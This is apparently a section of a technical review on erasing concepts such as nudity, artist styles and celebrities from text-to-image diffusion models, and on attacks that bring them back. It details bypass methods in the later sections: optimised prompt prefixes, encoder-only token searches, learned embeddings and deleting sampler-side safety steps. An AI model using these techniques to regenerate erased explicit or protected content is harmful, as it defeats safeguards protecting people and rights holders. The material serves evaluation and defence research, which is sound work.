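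*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the denoiser to pay less attention to the concept's name. The method adds noise to a few reference images of the concept, runs the denoiser with the name in the prompt, and collects the weights that each cross-attention layer gives to the name. The loss is the sum of the squares of those weights. Since the weights at each image position sum to one, reducing the weight on "Van Gogh" shifts attention to the rest of the prompt. The loss contains no noise prediction, so it doesn't specify what the picture should look like.

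Zhang and colleagues needed as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds, to erase a concept by updating the cross-attention layers. When they updated the whole denoiser instead, the model sometimes broke down before it had lost the concept. They measured success with a memorisation score, which is the similarity between the embedding of the concept's name and the text embedding that best reproduces a set of pictures of the concept. For Van Gogh, the score fell from 0.916 to 0.684.

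That drop shows that the name has been separated from the pictures, but not that the model can no longer produce them. The search could well have found an embedding that reproduces them perfectly but is further from the name. The score fits the paper's definition of forgetting, which is to separate a concept's prompts from its visual content, but a model can meet that definition and still be able to draw the concept.

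### Training the wrong way

Gradient ascent, the crudest option, raises the denoiser's error in predicting noise on pictures of the concept, whereas ordinary training lowers that error on captioned pictures. Gradient ascent needs no anchor or frozen teacher, but it gives the denoiser no correct prediction to learn. A prediction can be wrong in any direction and by any amount, so training has no natural stopping point.

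Kumari and colleagues used a version of retraining that rewards the denoiser's error on the erased concept as a baseline. They stopped rewarding the error once it reached a set level and penalised large changes to the weights, but longer training still led to noisy images and damaged related concepts. For example, when the baseline removed the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2, it altered pictures of BB-8, another robot from the series, more than their own method did.

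Task vectors get a similar effect by a safer path. As Lu and colleagues describe the method, which Pham and colleagues applied to concept erasure in 2024, a developer first trains the denoiser to produce the concept more readily. The difference between the new and old weights is the task vector, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

θ_erased = θ − α(θ_trained − θ)

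If training towards Van Gogh raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then subtracting that change from the original weight with α = 1 gives 0.47 in the erased model. This assumes that the opposite change in the weights has the opposite effect on the pictures, which holds for small changes but becomes less reliable for large ones.

For a single training step, gradient ascent and subtracting a task vector are identical. A normal step moves the weights against the gradient of the error, so subtracting that step moves them along the gradient. Over many steps, the two methods differ. Gradient ascent keeps moving the weights in whichever direction increases the error fastest, even when the model stops producing sensible images. A task vector comes from ordinary training, during which the model keeps working, and only the final subtraction moves the weights in the opposite direction.

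Lu and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with the two versions of ESD, using prompts that named the erased concepts.

| Method | Erased concept still recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |

All four methods appear to work when tested only with the concept's name, and they differ mainly in collateral damage. Based on what the models generated in place of the concept, Lu and colleagues placed gradient ascent and task vectors closer to destruction and both versions of ESD closer to avoidance. Since this includes ESD-u, which doesn't change the cross-attention layers, changing layers that don't read the prompt isn't enough to destroy a concept when the loss trains only the prompted branch.

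### Choosing the weights by their gradients

Both versions of ESD choose which weights to change by their place in the network, whereas *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for saliency unlearning, chooses them by their effect on the concept. It computes the gradient of the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures of the concept. A large gradient for a weight means that a small change to it would strongly affect how well the model predicts the noise in those pictures. SalUn updates the half of the weights with the largest gradients and freezes the rest.

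The loss has two parts:

L = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c′) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + β · L_keep

In the first part, z_t is a noised picture of the concept c, and training makes the prediction for c match the prediction for some other concept c′. The second part, L_keep, is the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures that the developer wants the model to keep producing. The method therefore needs two sets of images, one to forget and one to keep, whereas ESD needs only the concept's name. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They advise against unlearning techniques, among others, when training data is scarce, because the results depend heavily on the amount of data.

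The choice of weights mattered. When Fan and colleagues replaced gradient-based selection with random selection in a small model trained on ten object classes, some pictures for the erased class, "airplane", turned into noise, and pictures of other classes got worse. In Stable Diffusion, they erased the same ten object classes that Gandikota and colleagues had used. A classifier no longer recognised the erased class in 99.82 percent of SalUn's pictures, 99.40 percent of ESD's and 42.54 percent of Forget-Me-Not's. Average FID on the remaining classes was 1.22 for SalUn, 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not.

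Fan and colleagues found churches in 1.4 percent of pictures after erasing them with ESD, but the original study by Gandikota and colleagues found them in 54.2 percent. Both studies used simple prompts with the class name and the same type of classifier, so the gap probably comes from different settings for ESD itself. The three methods can be compared within Fan and colleagues' experiment, but readers can infer little from SalUn's 99.82 percent about how it would compare with ESD in another study.

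### Adding pictures to the prompts

Erasing a concept under one fixed name misses other descriptions of it, and training on pictures can damage things that only look similar. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) tries to address both problems with TICoE, a method that keeps ESD's loss and frozen teacher but changes their inputs.

For the text, TICoE uses a language model to write varied descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each training step, it mixes their embeddings with random positive weights that sum to one, so the loss covers the whole region between the embeddings and not just the embeddings themselves. A description whose embedding falls outside that region can still escape erasure.

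The original model generates 200 pictures of the concept from a simple prompt. At each training step, TICoE encodes one, adds noise, and makes copies at three-quarters and half of its size. A small transformer, trained together with the denoiser, combines the three versions and adds the result to the noised latent. The teacher and the student both make their predictions from this sum. TICoE starts from finished pictures that show the concept clearly through the last training step, whereas ESD's training images lose the concept as training goes on.

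Li and colleagues' main test was to erase guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With ordinary prompts, guns appeared in none of TICoE's pictures and 2 percent of ESD's. The gap was larger for similar-looking objects that the model should still draw. The original model produced a recognisable camera 92.5 percent of the time, TICoE 92.1 percent and ESD 68.3 percent. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also used images, did so only 39.7 percent of the time, so adding images can make the damage worse. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained this way learns to avoid incidental shapes, poses and backgrounds in the reference images.

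They also removed each half of the method in turn and tested the results with adversarial prompts. The recovery rate was 2 percent for the full method, 16 percent without the multi-scale image encoding and 38 percent without the mixed descriptions. The descriptions therefore seem to help more than the image encoding against unusual wording. The value of the image encoding is less certain, because a version with two image sizes did worse, at 26 percent, than the version without it. Every rate is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests a test of about 50 prompts, so different results on a few prompts could change the order.

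The additional descriptions alone don't explain the result, because when Li and colleagues gave ESD the same set, its recovery rate stayed at 20 percent and its score for cameras fell to 60.3 percent. TICoE took 52 minutes per concept, compared with 44 for ESD, but both methods' losses train only the prompted branch.

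## Erasing by editing attention weights or steering the sampler

Retraining a denoiser is slow because the developer has to search for weights that give the right predictions, one small step at a time. The key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers don't need a search. Each one takes a text vector c from the text encoder and multiplies it:

k = W_k c and v = W_v c

Both maps are linear, so a developer who knows what output a word should give can calculate a matrix that gives it. The developer also has little to edit, since the matrices make up 2.23 percent of the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

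### A formula in place of training

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, used this linearity in a method called UCE. The developer draws up a list E of words to erase and a list P of words to keep. Each erased word c_i gets a substitute c_i*, such as "art" for an artist's name, and its target is the output that the old matrix gave for the substitute, v_i* = W_old c_i*. The new matrix W minimises

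Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum sends erased words to their substitutes and the second holds kept words where they were. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution directly:

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

There is usually a third term, a small penalty on the total change to the matrix. It limits side effects and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes, guarantees that the inverse exists.

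A two-dimensional example shows what the formula can leave behind. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the old matrix leaves them unchanged, and the first output number is the strength of Van Gogh's style. The developer erases his name by substituting the output (0, 1) and keeps the name of a related artist. The formula then gives a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

| Text | Embedding and old output | New output |
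|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's name, erased | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Related artist, kept | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Painting's title, on neither list | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) |

The edit does exactly what the lists require, but the painting's title keeps 56 percent of its old style strength. The title's embedding is 0.35 times the erased name's embedding plus 0.75 times the related artist's, so a linear map's output for the title is the same mixture of its outputs for those two names. The edit changed only the output for the erased name. If the developer had preserved an unrelated word at (0, 1) instead of the related artist, both the title and the related artist would have lost the style completely.

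Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism in *Receler*. They argue that a model edited to erase "car" may still draw jeeps, because the edit only separates particular text from the picture and doesn't account for a jeep being a car. Their method puts small trained modules after the cross-attention layers, where they act on image features instead.

Since every target is an old output, the formula factors into W = W_old M, where M depends only on the word embeddings and is the same in every layer. Editing the matrices is therefore equivalent to transforming the embeddings and feeding them to the original layers. M nearly always has an inverse, and then the edited layers can still produce every old output from some embedding. In the example, the embedding (−0.33, 1.33) still produces (1, 0), Van Gogh's style at full strength, though perhaps no ordinary text has that embedding.

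UCE does well on the usual tests. On the ten object classes used to test ESD-u, a classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6 percent of UCE's pictures, about a fifth of ESD-u's rate. The classifier recognised the other nine classes in 79.8 percent, slightly more often than in the original model's pictures, although Gandikota and colleagues had given UCE no list of words to keep. Churches, which had often still appeared after erasure with ESD-u, were recognised in 8.4 percent of pictures after UCE erased them.

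They also tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and keeping the rest. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.32 in the original model to 30.08 with 100 artists erased and 21.06 with 500. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. A simpler explanation may be that the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, so a matrix can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly. With 1,000 names to erase or keep, the edited matrix has to be a compromise, and as the share of erased names grows, it probably maps more text towards the substitute.

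### Erasing the embedding that brings the concept back

Gong and colleagues start from the embeddings that a UCE edit leaves open. Their method, RECE, first applies UCE and then looks for the embedding c′ that makes the edited matrices reproduce the concept's old output most closely:

minimise over c′: Σ_l ‖W_l,new c′ − W_l,old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

The sum runs over all the key and value matrices, and this problem also has a direct solution. After a UCE edit, the erased word produced unrelated images, but c′ brought the concept back. RECE therefore erases c′ with the UCE formula, looks for the next embedding that restores the concept, and repeats.

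The term with λ penalises long embeddings. An embedding of length zero would require no change to the matrices, so the penalty limits the damage each round can do. When Gong and colleagues left it out, the model drew unrelated things poorly. The two-dimensional example shows why, because its matrix can satisfy only two constraints. Erasing (−0.33, 1.33) as well would add a third, so the matrix would fail either to erase the original name or to preserve the related artist.

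RECE took 3.4 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 1.2 for UCE and 3,720 for ESD. On the nudity benchmark, a detector found 646 body parts in the original model's images, 186 in UCE's and 66 in RECE's. To test the erasure of Van Gogh's style, Gong and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how different each erased model's images looked from the original model's. RECE changed images in Van Gogh's style more than UCE did (0.31 against 0.25) and images in other artists' styles slightly more (0.08 against 0.05). ESD-x changed the Van Gogh images most, at 0.40, but also changed the other artists' images by 0.26.

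The gains against deliberate searches were smaller. Across three kinds of prompt search, the average recovery rate for nudity fell from 64 percent with UCE to 48 percent with RECE. This is consistent with the algebra, because each round still leaves the matrices in the form W_old M. By the fourth round, the embedding that Gong and colleagues found no longer restored the concept, and they stopped there to avoid needless damage. But their search penalises long embeddings, so it can miss embeddings far from zero that still restore the concept.

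### A hundred concepts at once

UCE and RECE change the output for the concept's own words, but the text encoder also mixes information about the concept into the vectors for other words in the prompt. In "a photo of a puppy", for example, the vector for "photo" can contain information about the puppy. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's vector, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

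To erase "airplane", MACE first uses a formula like UCE's to give the other words in the prompt the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky" instead. It then trains a separate module for each concept with LoRA, a technique that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. This training takes 50 steps on eight generated pictures and reduces the attention that the concept's name receives where the concept appears in the picture.

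These steps use mostly low noise levels, because at high noise a portrait is still a vague face that could become anyone, and a change there would also affect people who share a name with the erased person. Finally, another least-squares formula combines the modules into one set of matrices, which should give each concept's words the same output as that concept's own module.

The combining step strongly affects the results. Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and tried to keep another 100. With the full method, 4.3 percent of pictures of the erased people were still recognisable, compared with 84.6 percent of pictures of the others. A simple weighted sum of the modules, with no preference for low noise levels, gave 0.1 and 32.2 percent. Replacing the weighted sum with the full method's formula, still without the noise preference, gave 18.7 and 61.8 percent, so the choice of noise levels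 contributed about as much as the formula to protecting the people meant to be kept.

MACE also works better than UCE when the prompt uses a synonym. Over ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased class in 8.5 percent of MACE's pictures when the prompt named the class and 10.5 percent when it used a synonym. For UCE, the figures were 13.5 and 23.2 percent. But training one module per concept takes time. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also points out that MACE relies on the denoising steps of diffusion models, so it doesn't work on generators that produce an image token by token.

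### Edits that leave the kept words exactly alone

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, return to a pure formula. They prove that UCE's least-squares compromise always leaves some error on the kept words, and they remove the error by restricting the edit. Write Δ for the change to the matrix and C_0 for the matrix whose columns are the kept embeddings. SPEED allows only changes with

Δ C_0 = 0

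so that every kept word gives precisely its old output. The method finds the directions at right angles to all the kept embeddings, called their null space, and projects Δ onto them. In the two-dimensional example, the related artist at (0.6, 0.8) leaves one free direction, (0.8, −0.6). The erased name has a component of 0.8 along it and the painting's title only 0.28, so the title again receives 35 percent of the change.

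The more words the developer protects, the fewer directions remain in which the weights can change without affecting those words. SPEED therefore makes an unprotected trial edit, measures how far each word on the list moves, and protects only those that move more than average. It then adds slight variations of these words to protect nearby concepts too. In a test that erased Van Gogh, the basic null-space method changed pictures in four other styles by an FID of 50.4, and the full method cut that to 29.4.

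SPEED also holds the embedding of the empty prompt fixed. Because the edit changes only the key and value matrices, this leaves the empty-prompt branch unchanged. Li and colleagues present the constraint as a way to preserve general image quality, and their tests show that it helps a little. But it guarantees avoidance, in the sense used earlier, because the model without a prompt is still as likely to generate images in Van Gogh's style as it was before the edit.

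Li and colleagues compared five methods, including Kumari and colleagues' retraining method, for erasing up to 100 celebrities while trying to keep another 100. The two percentages in each cell are for erasing 10 and 100 people, respectively, and the times are for erasing 100.

| Method | Time | Erased people recognised | Kept people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 92.0% / 90.2% | 89.7% / 89.7% |
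| Kumari and colleagues' method | 9,000 s | 60.8% / 42.9% | 77.9% / 58.8% |
| UCE | 2.1 s | 0.2% / 0.0% | 71.2% / 20.9% |
| RECE | 11.0 s | 0.3% / 2.4% | 67.4% / 23.7% |
| MACE | 1,736 s | 1.6% / 4.8% | 87.7% / 80.2% |
| SPEED | 5.0 s | 1.8% / 5.9% | 89.1% / 85.5% |

UCE's zero indicates a broken model rather than perfect erasure. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions had dropped from 26.5 to 13.5, so the pictures had little to do with any prompt. UCE's own test with 100 artists gave a different result, but it protected 900 names, while this one protected 100. Comparisons of these methods depend heavily on how much the developer thinks to protect.

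*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that any correction added to the attention matrices faces geometric limits on both erasure and preservation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes EMCID, a two-stage method that scales to more than 1,000 simultaneous edits.

### Small modules beside the weights

A developer can also leave the original matrices intact and add something next to them. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* does this with SPM, a module that changes a layer's output from Wx to

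y = Wx + (v_regᵀ x) · v_sig

The vector v_sig is a fixed correction, and v_reg determines how strongly each input x triggers it. Storing two vectors per layer takes about 0.05 percent of the model's size. Training resembles ESD's, with a target that points away from the concept. It adds a second loss that keeps the output steady for randomly sampled embeddings, mostly ones far from the concept.

When the model runs, a gate multiplies each correction by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. This number is the larger of two scores: the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the concept's, and the share of the tokens in the concept's name that appear in the prompt. The second score is there for long prompts. For example, a prompt describing a night sky over a village in Van Gogh's style had a similarity of only 0.46, but it contained his name, so the gate applied the correction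 in full.

The gate protects other concepts well. After SPM erased the cartoon dog Snoopy, pictures of Mickey Mouse differed from the original model's by an FID of 28, compared with 129 after ESD. The modules also work on other models derived from Stable Diffusion without retraining. In a scenario with 20 concepts and five models, SPM needed 24.5 GPU-hours and ESD about 70. However, each module adds 0.15 seconds to the three seconds a picture otherwise takes, so 20 modules double the time.

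It is less clear whether SPM erases enough. CLIP classified only 20 percent of its "Snoopy" pictures as the replacement concept, compared with 78 percent of ESD's. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* relies on sample images to argue that the erasure is sufficient. The gate also makes the erasure depend on the concept's name again. If a prompt gives a painting's title that shares no words with "Van Gogh", the gate depends on the similarity score alone, and a low score leaves the correction mostly off.

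### Guidance away from a concept

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, changed only the sampler. The ordinary guidance formula uses two predictions, with the user's prompt p and without it. Their method adds a third, with a text s that describes the unwanted content:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + w[ε(p) − ε(∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(s) − ε(∅)]

The new term γ subtracts the direction in which the unwanted text would take the picture. The factor μ, calculated separately for each number in the latent, controls where this happens:

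μ = min(1, g·|ε(p) − ε(s)|) if ε(p) − ε(s) < λ, and 0 otherwise

A larger scale g or threshold λ strengthens the suppression. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes a factor clipped at 1.)

In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.24 for the user's prompt. If the prediction for the unwanted text is 0.25 and g = 1,000, μ reaches its limit of 1 and γ is 0.05. At w = 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.05) = 0.125, compared with 0.50 under ordinary guidance. The sampler usually skips the correction in the first few steps to preserve the composition, and carries over part of each correction to the next step.

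The formula can fail to steer away from the concept when the prompt and the unwanted text mean nearly the same thing. With μ at 1, the bracket reduces to ε(p) − ε(s), which is then close to zero, so the sampler falls back on the empty-prompt branch. If the two predictions are identical, μ is zero and the correction disappears. This may partly explain why Zhu found that Safe Latent Diffusion leaked far more often on explicit prompts than on the benchmark's indirect ones.

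On that benchmark, which Schramowski and colleagues had compiled from real users' prompts, classifiers flagged 39 percent of the original model's images as inappropriate. Four settings of increasing strength reduced this to 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent. The classifiers' false positive rate is also about 9 percent, so the true share at the strongest setting could be smaller. FID worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 at that setting, but in a user study, participants rated the steered images as equal or better in quality in more than 60 percent of judgements.

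The method works only if the model retains the unwanted concept, because a model that had lost it would have no useful ε(s) to subtract. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore advise against removing all images of such content from the training data.

### Turning down features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder allows a more selective intervention. It is a small network that rewrites an activation, the list of numbers at one point in a layer, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, who use the tool to audit erased models, write out a common version, where h is the (normalised) activation:

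z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e))

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first line calculates a strength for every feature, and TopK sets all but the K largest to zero. The second line adds up the columns of W_d, one direction per feature, weighted by those strengths. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², so the autoencoder must learn a dictionary in which a few entries describe each activation well. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as an object or a kind of brushwork.

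*SAeUron* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the activations of a diffusion model and turns down the features linked to an unwanted concept while the model runs. If a feature has strength 5, reducing it to zero subtracts five times its direction from the activation and leaves the other features unchanged. The denoiser's weights don't change, and a developer can see which features the method suppresses. *SAeUron* reports the best results at the time on UnlearnCanvas, an unlearning benchmark, with a 10 percent increase in generation time.

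The quality of the autoencoder's dictionary limits how well a concept can be erased. SAeUron could suppress some concepts absent from the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately. Autoencoders can also spread one concept over many features or mix several concepts in one feature. Two later methods change the training to prevent this. *SAEmnesia* (2025) supervises the autoencoder so that each concept concentrates in its own features, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a loss that separates the activation patterns of different concepts.

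### Leaving the step out

Like output filters, Safe Latent Diffusion and SAeUron can protect a company's own service but do little once the weights are public. Gong and colleagues note that anyone can bypass Safe Latent Diffusion by deleting its code, and whoever runs the model can likewise skip SAeUron, which is also a separate step. Neither method changes the model's weights, so without the added step every prompt is as likely to produce the concept as before.

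SPM has the same weakness when a developer distributes the modules separately. The developer could add the product v_sig v_regᵀ to W permanently. But a fixed matrix can't include the gate, which changes with each prompt, so the correction would apply at full strength to every prompt and other concepts would lose some of their protection. UCE, RECE, MACE and SPEED change the released matrices themselves, so there is no separate step to delete. Someone who wants the concept back has to recover it from the edited model or get the original weights elsewhere.

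## Other words and learned embeddings

Someone who can't get a Van Gogh by typing the painter's name can change the prompt without changing the model. The mildest change is to use related words. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, used SPM, the method with small gated modules, to erase "Van Gogh style" and then prompted the model for a painting of a starry night. The picture still came out in his style, which is consistent with SPM's dependence on the erased name. One picture doesn't establish a rate, but Kumari and colleagues saw the same thing after erasing Van Gogh with a different method. The same can happen with other concepts, because captions imply things that they don't name. For example, unedited Stable Diffusion draws the Eiffel Tower when the prompt mentions only a landmark of Paris.

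Fuchi and Takagi test erased models with prompts that suggest the concept without naming it. A language model writes the prompts, and the test keeps those that make the original model produce the concept. The erased model scores zero if two checking models both detect the concept in its picture. Otherwise, the score is the similarity between its picture and the original model's. Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 methods on 18 concepts, and many of the models with an erased object did badly. Similarity is an awkward measure here, since the original model's picture contains the concept and a thorough erasure should change it. But the test needs no access to the weights, so any user could run into the same failures by accident.

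### Searching for the words

UnlearnDiffAtk, a probe from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, automates the choice of words. It holds the weights, starting noise, guidance and original prompt fixed, and varies only a few tokens (the word fragments that a text encoder reads) in front of the prompt. The search starts from a target picture that shows the concept and looks for the text c′ that minimises

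E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c′)‖²

where z_t is the target picture's latent with noise ε added. This is the ordinary training loss, except that the search adjusts the text and leaves the weights alone.

The method uses the diffusion model as a classifier. If a prompt helps the denoiser predict the noise added to a picture, the picture is probable under that prompt. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that the prompt is also a probable label for the picture. The method therefore searches for the words that best caption a Van Gogh according to the erased model's predictions.

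Zhang and colleagues tried this on four models with Van Gogh's style erased, using 50 prompts that named him. They classified the results with a 129-style classifier.

| Method | First choice is Van Gogh, before and after the search | Van Gogh in top three, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% / 32% | 16% / 76% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% / 56% | 32% / 90% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 12% / 77% | 52% / 92% |
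| UCE | 62% / 94% | 78% / 100% |

Fifty prompts can't give a rate of 77 percent, and a later paper from the same group reports 72. The recovery rates include prompts that worked without any search, which for UCE was most of them. Erased objects also came back. With ESD, the rate rose from 14 to 60 percent for churches and from 2 to 24 percent for garbage trucks. With Forget-Me-Not, it reached at least 96 percent for all four objects tested.

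ESD failed on 20 percent of unaltered nudity prompts, 58 percent with random text in front and 76 percent with optimised text. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from adding arbitrary words and trying repeatedly, rather than from optimising the text. This makes the result more worrying for developers, since ordinary users also type odd prompts and try again.

The search doesn't need the original model either. When the target pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, ESD's recovery rate was 34 percent for Van Gogh and 60 percent for churches, almost the same as with the 1.4 pictures.

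Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, went further and searched without the erased model. Their probe, Ring-A-Bell, uses only a text encoder, f. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the concept, and averages the differences between their embeddings:

ĉ = (1/N) Σ [f(prompt with concept) − f(same prompt without it)]

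For Van Gogh, one pair might be "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh" and "a harbour". The probe adds a multiple of ĉ to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then searches for real tokens whose embedding is close to the sum. This can work because methods such as ESD and UCE leave the text encoder unchanged, so it still represents how the concept relates to other words.

On 95 nudity prompts, the search raised the rate from 13 to 36 percent for ESD and from 59 to 89 percent for Kumari and colleagues' method. Counting a prompt as successful if any of three versions of the search worked, ESD's rate was 56 percent. The unedited model's rate also rose, from 53 to 94 percent. Part of the increase therefore comes from prompts that elicit nudity more strongly, rather than from a weakness specific to erasure.

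### Embeddings that match no word

A text encoder first looks up a vector for each token and then processes the whole sequence. Real prompts can use only the vectors in its vocabulary. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, removed that limit. They used textual inversion, a technique that adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and trains its vector v on a few pictures:

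v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, v)‖²

The loss is the same as UnlearnDiffAtk's, but v can be any vector. The erased model's weights stay frozen. The researchers used six pictures for each style, 30 for each object and 25 for each face, all from an image search.

Pham and colleagues tested seven erasers, which they believed were all the published ones for Stable Diffusion at the time, including two not yet described here, Selective Amnesia and negative prompts. Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce substitute pictures for the concept's name, while penalising changes to weights that matter for other pictures. A negative prompt changes only the sampler, replacing the empty-prompt prediction with the prediction for the unwanted concept. Plain textual inversion failed against negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, so the team changed the loss for those two to account for the altered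 guidance.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and two celebrities, with 500 pictures for each.

| Method | Objects: name / learned embedding | Faces: name / learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, by name | 77.9% | 90.9% |
| ESD | 0.2% / 60.1% | 0.4% / 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% / 59.4% | 0.0% / 62.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% / 44.6% | 0.3% / 47.0% |
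| Kumari and colleagues' method | 0.04% / 45.5% | 1.9% / 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% / 40.3% | 4.8% / 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% / 76.2% | 44.7% / 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 23.0% / 79.5% | 5.0% / 72.3% |

For styles, 50 participants rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, that a picture matched the artist's real works. The average rating rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the learned embedding, which was higher than for the original model's imitations. For nudity, the average number of detections rose from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the original model.

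Pham and colleagues write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", but their own results vary by method and concept. After Forget-Me-Not had erased churches and English springer spaniels, no learned embedding brought either back, and chain saws returned in only 0.2 percent of pictures. After ESD had erased churches, learned embeddings produced them more often than the original model had when prompted by name. Golf balls erased by ESD returned in 29 percent of pictures, compared with 96 percent for the original model. Where the search failed, the model may have lost the concept. But some of these models had also lost much else, since the samples the researchers show are poor even for unrelated prompts.

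### Are the erasers input filters?

Pham and colleagues conclude that the erasure methods act like input filters, which block certain words but leave the model able to draw the concept. As further evidence, they used embeddings learned on erased models in the original Stable Diffusion, which also produced Van Gogh's style. They show images of this for four of the seven methods but don't report a recovery rate.

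The transfer test is more informative than it may seem, because an embedding that merely undid the edit shouldn't transfer. In the earlier two-dimensional example of UCE, the embedding (−0.33, 1.33) restored Van Gogh's style at full strength in the edited model. In the original model, the same embedding gives a style strength of −0.33. An embedding that works in both models is more like the painting's title, a description that the edit never reached. (The example leaves out the text encoder, so it only illustrates the point.)

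That fits avoidance, but "input filter" is too strong a name for it. A filter would leave the model itself unchanged, whereas these edits often damaged nearby concepts and made some objects hard to recover with any embedding. In the conference version of the paper, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) conclude more cautiously that "some degree of input filtering is occurring", which the results support for most of the concepts they tested.

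A more basic objection is that the embedding itself may supply the style. Researchers developed textual inversion to teach a model things it had never seen, such as a user's own pet or toy. If six paintings are enough to teach Van Gogh's style to a model that has lost it, recovering the style doesn't show whether the weights retained any of it. The transfer test can't settle this, because an embedding that represents the style in terms of colour and brushwork would also work in both models.

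Pham and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran two controls. In the first, they used textual inversion on four film characters in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images, and the method worked much better for them than for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099, who appear rarely or not at all. In the second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros, and that model was worse at producing zeros from a learned embedding.

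Both controls gave results in the expected direction, but neither shows how much to subtract from the recovery rates in the table. A result described only as "worse" could still include partial success. The characters differ in how hard they are to draw, and a model of handwritten digits has far fewer related concepts to combine than Stable Diffusion does. A style may also be easier to assemble from parts than one person's face, so the correction probably varies between concepts.

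The deciding control would be a model with the same architecture and text encoder as the erased one, but never trained on the style. An auditor would give both models the same reference pictures and the same amount of searching, then compare their recovery rates. If the control reached 30 percent and the erased model 70, the 40-point gap would be evidence that the erased model had retained some knowledge of the style. If both reached 70, the result would show only that the style is easy to teach.

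An easier check is to train the embedding on only a narrow part of the concept, such as Van Gogh's paintings of wheat fields. If that embedding also made portraits resemble his actual portraits, in ways it couldn't have learned from the wheat fields, that knowledge would have to come from the model.

### Training against the search

If a search can find prompts that restore a concept, a developer can run the search during training and erase what it finds. RECE does this with a formula. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, do it by gradient descent in a method called AdvUnlearn. Each round has two steps:

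1. With the weights fixed, search for a prefix to the concept's name that makes the current model's prediction match the original model's prediction for the concept. This gives an adversarial prompt, c*.
2. With c* fixed, update the weights to reduce ESD's loss for c*, plus a penalty for changing the predictions for a sample of prompts to keep.

The penalty limits the loss of image quality. Without it, the recovery rate for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 73 percent with plain ESD to 43 percent, but FID worsened from 18.2 to 26.5, compared with 16.7 for the original model. Adding the penalty lowered FID to 19.9, but the recovery rate rose to 65 percent. The kept prompts were 243 simple descriptions of objects, from which a language model had removed any related to the erased concept.

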